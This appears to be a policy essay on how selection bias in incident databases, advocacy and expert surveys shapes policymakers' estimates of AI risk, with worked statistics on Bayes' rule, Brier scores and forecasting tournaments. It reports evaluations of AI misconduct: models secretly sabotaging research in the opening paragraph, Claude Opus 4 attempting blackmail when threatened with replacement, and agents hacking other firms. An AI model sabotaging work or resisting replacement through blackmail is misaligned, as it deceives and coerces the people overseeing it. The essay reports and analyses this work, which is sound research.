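Researchers who report a demonstration should say how many trials they ran, how often the behavior occurred, and how often it occurred when they removed the supposed cause. Lynch and colleagues ran a scenario 20 times on each of 12 models to test whether the models would secretly sabotage a research project. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 runs. The method used for the study's error bars gives a plausible range of 34 to 74 percent for its true rate in that scenario, and a range of up to 16 percent for a model that never did it in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues therefore warned against using their results to rank models. They had also searched for failures mainly in a few models, so a low score for another model might only mean that nobody had found the version of the scenario in which it would fail.

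The committee also needs to know what people did during the test, from writing the goal to clicking the buttons, because those details change the meaning of the TaskRabbit story. Realism is harder to quantify, but researchers can report whether they adjusted the scenario until the behaviour appeared, whether the model had an honest alternative, and how often its output included a remark that it might be in a test. Such remarks appeared in 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs.

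None of this has to take long. Clark could have told Dunn nearly all of the following in 2025, and a witness today could add the last sentence:

Researchers tested Claude Opus 4 in 100 runs of a story set in an invented company. They had revised the story to make bad behaviour more likely and to leave the model no honest way to reach its goal. The model tried to blackmail someone in 96 runs, though nobody had told it to. It never did so when the story had neither a threat of replacement nor a conflicting goal. When the researchers published these results, they knew of no such case in real use. A later model, trained on similar stories, scored close to zero for blackmail.

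## What recorded incidents leave out

The researchers who ran the blackmail test counted every run, so they could report how often no blackmail occurred. Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone counts the harmless uses of AI systems. A policymaker usually hears of an incident because somebody went looking for one, which affects what the policymaker can infer from it about how common the harm is.

### How selection changes the evidence

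Bayes' rule shows how much. Written in terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if claim A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if claim B is true)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence fits both claims equally well and should not change anyone's mind.

Suppose a policymaker thinks an AI system's rate of harm is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 uses or 1 in 100,000. An advocate searches all the uses and shows the policymaker a harmful case if there is one. If harms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the rate of harm and n is the number of uses.

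| How the policymaker comes to see a case | Chance if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 100,000 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate searches 1,000,000 uses | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 1.0 | 50% |
| Advocate searches 10,000 uses | 63% | 10% | 6.6 | 87% |
| Policymaker picks one use at random | 0.01% | 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

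With a million uses, there would be about 100 harms at the higher rate and 10 at the lower one, so the advocate would almost certainly have a case to show either way. Even if the case is shocking and accurate, it should leave the policymaker as unsure about the rate as before. With 10,000 uses, the same case would be useful evidence for the higher rate, because at the lower rate the advocate would usually have found nothing.

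Facial recognition is closer to the first row, because US police have run millions of searches. There would almost certainly be a case like Robert Williams's to tell Congress about whether 1 search in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 led to a wrongful arrest.

A search that finds no harm is also evidence, though people rarely publicize one. If the advocate went through 10,000 uses and found no harm, the policymaker should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 29 percent. If a search of a million uses found none, the policymaker should suspect that both rates were too high.

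A full count of the harms would easily distinguish the higher rate, with 100 harms, from the lower rate, with 10, but a partial count might not. A list that included 5 percent of the 100 harms would have five entries, and so would a list that included 50 percent of the 10.

### An experiment with hidden numbers

People who know how cases were selected could correct for the selection, and *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether they do. In a University of Bonn laboratory, a computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more for estimating the average accurately. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to reach three. Participants had to answer questions about this procedure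 correctly before they could start.

In one round the first number was 150, and people who guessed "high" then saw 110, 150 and 110. These four visible numbers average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so a sensible guess for each was 70, which makes the best estimate of the average of all six 110. The 74 participants who had to work this out for themselves gave a mean answer of 119. A control group of 38, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, gave a mean of 110.

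Participants were split, which the mean of 119 does not show. Among those who used a consistent method, in this and two similar versions of the experiment, 87 percent either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. Practice with feedback didn't help. A short on-screen reminder of the hidden numbers cut the error by about half, and Enke concludes that many people had not thought of them. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found that people strongly neglected selection in an investment game where they learned from the results of others.

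The participants were not officials, and incidents are messier than numbers. But a legislator at a hearing has a harder task than the participants did, because the witness seldom explains how many cases were available or why they chose this one.

### How the databases find their cases

A database of incidents should be less selective than an advocate, because its editors try to collect every case they can. Three large databases, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), depend mostly on the press.

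The AI Incident Database relies on people who read about an incident and submit the article. Editors then decide whether it describes a distinct event of alleged harm or near harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 84 percent of the database's 5,866 submissions, so what a small group reads strongly influences what the database contains. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), AIAAIC also takes public submissions, mainly news and trade articles, which its editors review.

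The OECD monitor is largely automatic. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of the incidents and hazards worldwide.

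Automation makes the monitor much bigger than the other collections but also less tidy. On 5 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The previous day's entries included two for the same fall in the price of bitcoin. The hazards included an investor's warning about human extinction and Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot. One incident was a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and police stopped before the victim lost any money, although the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. The monitor also stops adding articles to an event after four days, so follow-up stories can become new entries. Someone who quotes the total in a speech without reading the entries won't notice these problems.

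### What reliance on the press does to the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to appear in an incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident.

Small differences at each filter add up. Suppose one kind of harm has a 90 percent chance of passing each of the six, and another has a 50 percent chance. The database would catch 53 percent of the first kind and less than 2 percent of the second. If the two were equally common, the first would appear 34 times as often. (These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

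A shocking chatbot reply that spreads online in the United States easily passes the filters, according to Mengesha and colleagues. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably does not. The hiring program that quietly turns away qualified applicants would also fail the first or second filter. So the databases overrepresent sudden, dramatic harms to people who can make themselves heard, and these are the harms policymakers are most likely to know about already.

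The language of news reports affects which incidents a database records, and later efforts to fill the gaps can make old incidents look new. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 109 entries that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026. Atherton, an editor at the database, had been searching news and fact-checking sites in southeastern Europe for incidents it had missed. The new entries include fake medical advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria, several of them from 2024. Before the search, these countries would have looked safer than they were. Afterwards, anyone who counted entries by the date they were added would see a wave of Balkan scams in 2026, though most of them had happened earlier.

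News coverage also varies by country and by politics. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify 12,385 English-language articles from six countries that reported negative effects of AI. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45 percent of the South African articles but only 25 percent of the Israeli ones. In the United States, 43 percent of articles from right-wing outlets covered malicious uses of AI, compared with 36 percent from left-wing outlets. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 26 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 37 percent from left-wing outlets. Overreliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions was the least covered of the seven categories, at 9 percent overall. A database built from these articles would contain few cases of gradual dependence on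 AI, even if it were common.

Some industries attract more reporters than others. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found 600 entries in the OECD monitor that affected American workers between January 2023 and August 2024. They were concentrated in arts and entertainment, when the Hollywood strikes were constantly in the news. Ledford had no independent measure of harm in each industry, so it is reasonable to suspect that arts and entertainment was overrepresented, but the data can't confirm it. The AI Incident Database had no category for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents by keyword and sorted the results by hand, finding 57 that concerned labour. An official who wanted to know about AI at work could easily have missed most of them.

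Even incidents that get into a database receive very different amounts of attention. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the 4,743 reports attached to them. The average was about five reports per incident, but some incidents had a single report and another had 58. Only 48 incidents had a report that the database's editors had tagged as a public response from someone involved.

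Richards and colleagues accept that press reports rarely contain enough technical detail to help engineers prevent future failures. They think the database is more useful as a record of how society reacts. For example, many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system drew little or no formal response, while deepfakes by unknown people produced the strongest demands for new laws. The TAKE IT DOWN Act fits this pattern, but the pattern shows which harms cause controversy and is weak evidence of which are most common.

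### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total, according to TIME, which used the AI Incident Database. It noted that the rise partly reflected more media coverage. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

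If any one of them doubles while the others stay the same, the count doubles too. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver, and in February 2026 that they had passed 200 million. If its crash rate had stayed the same, the company would have had about as many crashes in those seven months as in all its earlier history.

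The OECD divides incidents by all AI-related news events, which helps show whether incidents are rising only because the press writes more about AI. According to a summary of a presentation by the OECD (2026), the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI events was stable. By December the monitor's website said that the share had fallen. But the share doesn't measure the rate of harm, because a surge in product announcements would lower it without making anyone safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) has a more modest aim and tracks how coverage shifts between 14 themes.

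Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating exposure and harm separately, then asking whether each is rising or falling. They tried this on conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a chatbot as causing harm if it encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cases of self-harm or suicide in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
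| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, the total number of harmful responses rose while the rate per conversation fell. Someone who saw only the number of cases would have missed the falling rate. The team's model gave a 59 percent chance that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had not, and a 10 percent chance that harm per conversation had risen too. Otherwise the trend was too uncertain to classify.

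The estimates are rough and probably too high. They are based on applying OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every company's chatbots, and the figures for harmful responses come from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging. The trend is more reliable, because an error that is the same in both years cancels out.

The AI Incident Database alone would have been a poor guide. It had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. But when the team's software estimated how many harms each entry described, the total rose at least 5,000-fold, from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries about large groups of users or chatbots.

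Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow from the way health agencies follow an epidemic when many cases go unreported. They sort each type of harm into one of six phases:

1. no evidenced occurrence
2. rare occurrence
3. rapid expansion, without effective controls
4. endemic and unmitigated, meaning persistently common
5. endemic and mitigated
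6. rare and mitigated

Each phase calls for different measures, such as early-warning monitoring for a rare harm or compulsory audits for a common one. Statistical models of the incident data were inadequate for choosing the phase, so the proposal leaves the decision to a panel of experts who also look at exposure, reporting delays and media attention. The result therefore depends on who sits on the panel, but the panel must at least consider what the incident count leaves out.

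Abraham and colleagues warn that the AI Incident Database overrepresents high-profile cases and underrepresents minor ones. If its editors flagged the least typical entries, people who used one as an example would have less excuse for presenting it as normal. Such flags are needed because the press treats even informal statements from the database as research. In early 2026, a post on its blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the *Guardian* ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

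### Where someone counts the exposure

The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where specialists investigate accidents and publish what they find, and airlines record their flights, so regulators can calculate accidents per flight. The database lacks both kinds of information. Specialists have occasionally investigated AI accidents in this way. After the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, official investigators published detailed reports, and a later study used them to identify 24 sources of risk. A newspaper article would rarely have enough detail for that kind of analysis.

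In California, companies that test self-driving cars on public roads must report collisions, and the state also has records of the miles they drive. A legislator there can use these records to estimate the number of collisions per million miles and see whether it is improving. The AI Incident Database could not be used for this. It had only 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in more than half of the months, and reports arrived 170 days late on average.

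Miles are a good measure of exposure for cars, though a mile in a crowded city is more dangerous than one on an empty road. Other AI systems have no obvious unit. A chatbot's exposure could be measured in users, conversations or hours, and a company might prefer whichever made its product look safest. For deliberate attacks, the natural measure is the number of attempts, which criminals do not report. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

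### What reporting laws could add

Mandatory reporting would reduce the dependence on journalists, because a company would have to disclose a serious incident even if no victim had contacted the press. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine these reports or publish them, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

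California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are narrower. They apply to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. They could reveal events like the Hugging Face breach that a company might otherwise keep quiet, but they would not have required anyone to report Robert Williams's arrest or a biased hiring program. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents.

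Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the European AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the EU AI Act applies.

A new reporting duty will probably make the number of known incidents jump, because companies will disclose events they would previously have kept private. The jump alone would not mean that AI had become more dangerous. Policymakers would have a better list of cases, but to calculate the rate of incidents they would also need companies to report how much people use each system. California's rules for self-driving cars show that such reporting is possible.

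### Harms that have never happened

Even a perfect database would have no entries for harms that have not happened. If a harm has not occurred in n independent uses, its true rate is unlikely to be above about 3/n, because a higher rate would have given less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases. A billion uses without a particular harm would be good evidence that its rate was below three in a billion, if someone would have noticed the harm.

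This reasoning is much less informative about catastrophes, for which exposure may be measured in years rather than uses. By the same standard, ten years without an AI catastrophe would rule out only annual risks above about 26 percent. The record would be consistent with an annual risk of either 1 percent or 20 percent, although almost any government would treat the two very differently. Even the 26 percent limit assumes that next year's systems will be no more dangerous than those of the past decade, and a list of past incidents cannot show whether that is true.

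## What a calibrated view of AI risk would be

Policymakers have to act on some estimate of AI risk even when they can't get one from the record of incidents. They can realistically aim to be calibrated, meaning that things they call 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration applies to many judgments taken together, so an official who gave a 10 percent chance to something that then happened may have been right to do so.

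### The Brier score

The usual measure of such judgments is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to each statement and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). A lower score is better.

Suppose an official says "90 percent" about a set of statements, and 60 percent of them are true. The expected score is

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

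If the official had said "60 percent", it would have been

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

In general, someone who says p when the true share is q has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.09 for the official who said 90 percent. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50 percent would score 0.25, which is better than the official's expected score of 0.33.

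Good calibration does not guarantee accuracy. In this invented example, three officials judge the same 100 statements, half of which are true.

| | Estimate for 50 statements, 40 of them true | Estimate for the other 50, 10 of them true | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Official B | 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Official C | 100% | 0% | No | 0.20 |

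Official C scores better than Official A, despite being overconfident, because C can tell the true statements from the false ones and A, though perfectly calibrated, can't. Confidence is how far an estimate lies from 50 percent, and it is a fault only when the person's knowledge doesn't justify it.

Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. An official may reasonably worry more about a 1 percent chance of an epidemic designed with AI than about a 90 percent chance of more spam. So a survey that finds officials very worried about AI, or not worried at all, does not show that they are miscalibrated.

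### How well security officials judge uncertainty

When national security officials say a statement has a 90 percent chance of being true, it is true about 60 percent of the time. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 such officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. About three quarters were military officers, and all were studying at one of four defence colleges. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

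When the officials rated statements 90 percent likely to be true, the statements were true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50 percent. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

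Friedman gave a random subset of the officials a text, which took about two minutes to read, explaining that earlier groups had been overconfident. Those who read it had an average score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. Even the officials who read the text did worse on average than someone who always said 50 percent. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

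The officials were also answering quickly, without staff or documents. Slower, more formal work may remove their overconfidence or even reverse it. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident.

Friedman also found that officials' probability estimates depend on how the question is worded. He asked some officials for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110 percent, because people tended to believe whichever statement they saw. Asking officials for the chance that AI will cause a disaster may therefore produce a higher estimate of the risk than asking for the chance that it won't.

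### Why rare harms are hard to score

Friedman could score the officials because each statement turned out true or false. With enough outcomes, researchers can check even forecasts about the distant future. *The knowability of the future* compared the prices of about a million prediction-market contracts with what happened, and found that events the markets gave a p percent chance occurred about p percent of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low.

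Checking whether estimates are calibrated takes many more outcomes for rare harms than for common ones. Suppose an official gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none happens. The chance of that is 37 percent if the true probability of each is 1 percent and 13 percent if it is 2 percent, so the result does little to show which figure is closer. Errors about rare events also add very little to the Brier score. An official who says 10 percent when the truth is 1 percent has overestimated the risk tenfold, but the error adds just 0.008 to the expected score.

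An unprecedented catastrophe has no base rate and could happen only once, so nobody will ever be able to score a set of such forecasts. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up a probability for one, in response to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10 percent. Harford is right that such a number can look like a measurement when it isn't one, but leaving numbers out does not make people more careful. Some of Friedman's officials used words instead of percentages, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. Numbers at least show how much people disagree, since two people can both call a risk "serious" when their estimates of it differ by a factor of 30.

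### How far informed people differ

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has collected the most systematic estimates of catastrophic risk. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

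The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's latest figures on catastrophe, collected in May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. The last row comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which reports the median forecast of four leading AI models in September 2026, using almost the same definition.

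| Median chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Even the four AI models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The best models now match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that nobody yet knows how quickly this skill declines on unusual ones.

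A median also doesn't show how far individuals differ. In another of the institute's projects, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked through each other's arguments. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. The gap remained after all this study, so it can't be due only to which stories each side had heard.

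The numbers also depend on who takes part in such projects, so anyone who quotes "the experts" to a committee is relying on a selection too. In the 2022 tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI catastrophe.

Track records have not settled the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 tournament questions that had answers by then. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation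 with their views on long-term risk.

Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a calibrated policymaker can't simply adopt the correct figure. The evidence makes some positions hard to defend, such as being certain that a catastrophe will happen or that it can't. Anyone who holds a firm view between those extremes should know that well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

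### What an official could be tested on

Officials could make forecasts that resolve within a year or two. For instance, they could forecast how much Americans will report losing to cyber-enabled crime in 2026. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025, and the institute's experts expect $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. An official's answers to a few dozen questions like this would show whether the official was generally overconfident, though the tournament results suggest they would reveal little about whether the official was right about catastrophe.

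The questions need exact wording. The institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models had already been released.

Estimates should also change with the scale of the harm. The experts' median estimate was a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, about 30 times their figure for a global catastrophe. An official who gave much the same answer to both questions would be responding to the idea of an AI disaster rather than its size. Ordinary people may also distinguish little between AI systems of different risk. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,421 people in Germany,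 Spain, France and the United States about 48 AI systems, from ones the Act bans to ones it barely regulates. Respondents considered all of them moderately risky.

Related estimates have to be consistent. The chance of a catastrophe caused by AI can't exceed the chance of one from any cause, and the chance by 2030 can't exceed the chance by 2050. The expert medians pass these checks. If AI progress is rapid, for example, they are 10 percent for an AI catastrophe this century and 15 percent for any catastrophe. Passing doesn't show that estimates are accurate, since someone who answered "zero" to everything would also pass. But an official whose estimates are inconsistent has made at least one error, even if no disaster ever occurs.

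The most useful test may be whether officials know which harms are common, which are rare but documented, and which nobody has seen. They could give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the number of known wrongful arrests from facial recognition in the United States, and do the same for other counts. If they are calibrated, about nine in ten of these ranges will contain the right number. They should also know which harms have no good count, such as biased hiring decisions.

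### Whether the choice of cases has misled policymakers

The choice of case studies distorts AI policy only if policymakers see an unrepresentative set of cases, infer from it how common harms are, fail to correct for how the cases were chosen, and act on the mistaken estimate.

There is good evidence that the cases are unrepresentative. Databases miss harms that get little attention, and advocates choose examples that persuade. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk in focus groups of conservatives and liberals. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that begins with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face breach, and ends with future catastrophes. The breach is included because it persuades people, though the story may all be true. Official documents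 can be unrepresentative in the other direction, as when early US strategy papers mostly cited technical advances and foreign rivals.

It is less certain that policymakers infer rates from these cases. The closest evidence is from the Chilean politicians whose ratings of a hospital depended more on one patient's story than on the complaint rate, but they were judging quality rather than estimating frequency.

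The evidence that people don't correct for selection comes mainly from the laboratory in Bonn, where many participants forgot about the numbers they couldn't see. Legislators have staff who could look for the missing cases. But the officials in Friedman's study, whose careers depend partly on judging uncertainty, allowed for too little of it until someone pointed this out. Most policymakers probably wouldn't correct for selection unprompted either.

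The last premise has the weakest support. Legislators could have passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and California's chatbot law even if they had known exactly how common the harms were. Correcting politicians' beliefs also does not always change their opinions.

Someone might give the premises probabilities of 95, 75, 75 and 50 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold. These numbers are only illustrative, but multiplying the first three gives a 53 percent chance that the choice of cases has distorted beliefs, and multiplying all four gives a 27 percent chance that it has also distorted decisions. It would be reasonable to treat the claim about beliefs as plausible and the claim about decisions as unproven.

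### Too alarmed or too calm

People who think policymakers are wrong about AI risk disagree about the direction of the error.

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue that policymakers are too alarmed. A technopanic is an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They accept that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics are levelheaded, but they say journalists and campaigners compete to make the most frightening claims. In their view, these claims push policymakers towards strict rules, which prevent inventions that would have helped people. This harm would also produce few memorable cases, because nobody can interview the beneficiaries of a product that never existed. But much of their evidence consists of statements they picked for being extreme, such as a call for airstrikes on rogue data centres.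 Such a selection doesn't show what most policymakers hear, let alone what they believe.

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, thinks talk of catastrophe has drawn attention away from harms that are already happening. Its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies talk about the end of civilisation because it makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and makes the companies seem like the only people who can control the technology. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction in September 2023, praised voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the AI Act.

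The sequence is suggestive, but a politician who sincerely believed the warning might also have repeated it, and legislatures have since kept passing laws about fake nude images and chatbots. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea more directly in 2025, in experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This counts against Kayser-Bril's view as it applies to public worry. Catastrophic risk could still crowd out immediate harms in a legislature, where time is more limited than a person's capacity to worry.

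People who fear a catastrophe think policymakers are too calm because nothing terrible has happened yet, even though AI is improving faster than most people expect. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

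This is strong evidence that people have been too slow to expect new capabilities. It is weaker evidence that they underestimate the danger, since more capable systems could also help defenders. The panel's figures for the smaller disaster fit the complacency view somewhat better. Members of the public gave a 35 percent chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62 percent. But the experts could be wrong, and none of this evidence is about policymakers.

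These views are partly compatible, because a policymaker could overestimate extinction, underestimate biased hiring and overlook the benefits of AI all at once. They predict different patterns of error:

| | Documented everyday harms | Future catastrophe | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of technopanic | No clear prediction | Overestimated | Underestimated |
| AlgorithmWatch | Underestimated | Overestimated | No clear prediction |
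| People worried about catastrophe | No clear prediction | Underestimated | No clear prediction |

### What surveys of officials have measured

To tell these patterns apart, researchers would have to ask a representative group of officials for separate estimates of AI's everyday harms, its benefits, and the chance of catastrophe. They could check the first two against counts and trial results, where these exist, but could compare the third only with the range of informed opinion. That comparison would show that a typical estimate of 60 percent or one in a billion was an outlier, but it could not settle whether 1 percent was a better estimate than 10 percent.

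No published survey appears to have done this. The closest is a survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) takes its inspiration from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to continue. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent of respondents thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level at which they would push for action.

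That result combines how likely respondents think a catastrophe is with how likely it would have to be for them to act, and a test of calibration has to separate the two. One respondent might think a catastrophe 30 percent likely and be willing to act at 20 percent, and another might think it 0.1 percent likely and be willing to act at 0.01 percent, yet both would be among the 61 percent. The sample was also small and unusually well informed. IST counts 111 respondents, including academics and former officials, and 93 percent of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

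Other surveys asked the right people or the right questions, but not both. The Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, but the published results are about how they use AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27 percent said AI had informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, so chatbots may now be selecting some of the cases they see. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) covered 18 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to an arms race, and measured likelihood separately from impact, but it surveyed 120 experts and 400 US voters.

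Putting the same questions to officials would be fairly easy, but the wording would need care. In a survey of the public linked to the 2022 tournament, rephrasing the question cut the median estimate of existential risk from 5 percent to about one in 15 million. Researchers who used only one version could have reported that the public was very worried or hardly worried at all. A survey of officials would need at least two wordings, randomly assigned to respondents, before anyone could say that officials were too alarmed or too calm.

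## Rules for choosing cases, and the evidence for each

Nobody has measured whether officials are too alarmed or too calm about AI risk, but someone still has to choose the cases for the next hearing. Advocates usually choose the cases most likely to persuade. A committee that cares more about accurate beliefs could use other rules, and experiments give some idea of how well those rules work.

### Choosing for effect

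Politicians have little attention to spare, which is the main argument for showing them the most striking cases. Members of the British parliament typically have three to five staff, many of whom mostly handle constituents' problems, according to leticiagarcia (2025), a policy adviser at ControlAI, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. ControlAI campaigns for strict rules on the most advanced AI. About 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians the adviser met were only somewhat familiar with AI.

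Some campaigners for AI safety urge one another to amplify whichever incidents would make their preferred policies look urgent. They argue that politicians act on a problem only once they feel it. They cite a US bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which had wide support, even from the industry, but spent months in committee with no recent attack to push it forward. The incidents are real, so the campaigners aren't advising anyone to lie. A dull presentation also does harm if it delays a good policy.

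ControlAI's own results look impressive. Between late 2024 and May 2025, the adviser briefed more than 70 members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures. The talking points included a statement by Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies on extinction risk, press coverage, and a laboratory study of scheming. A third of them then publicly backed a campaign that calls AI an extinction risk, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would support such strong wording.

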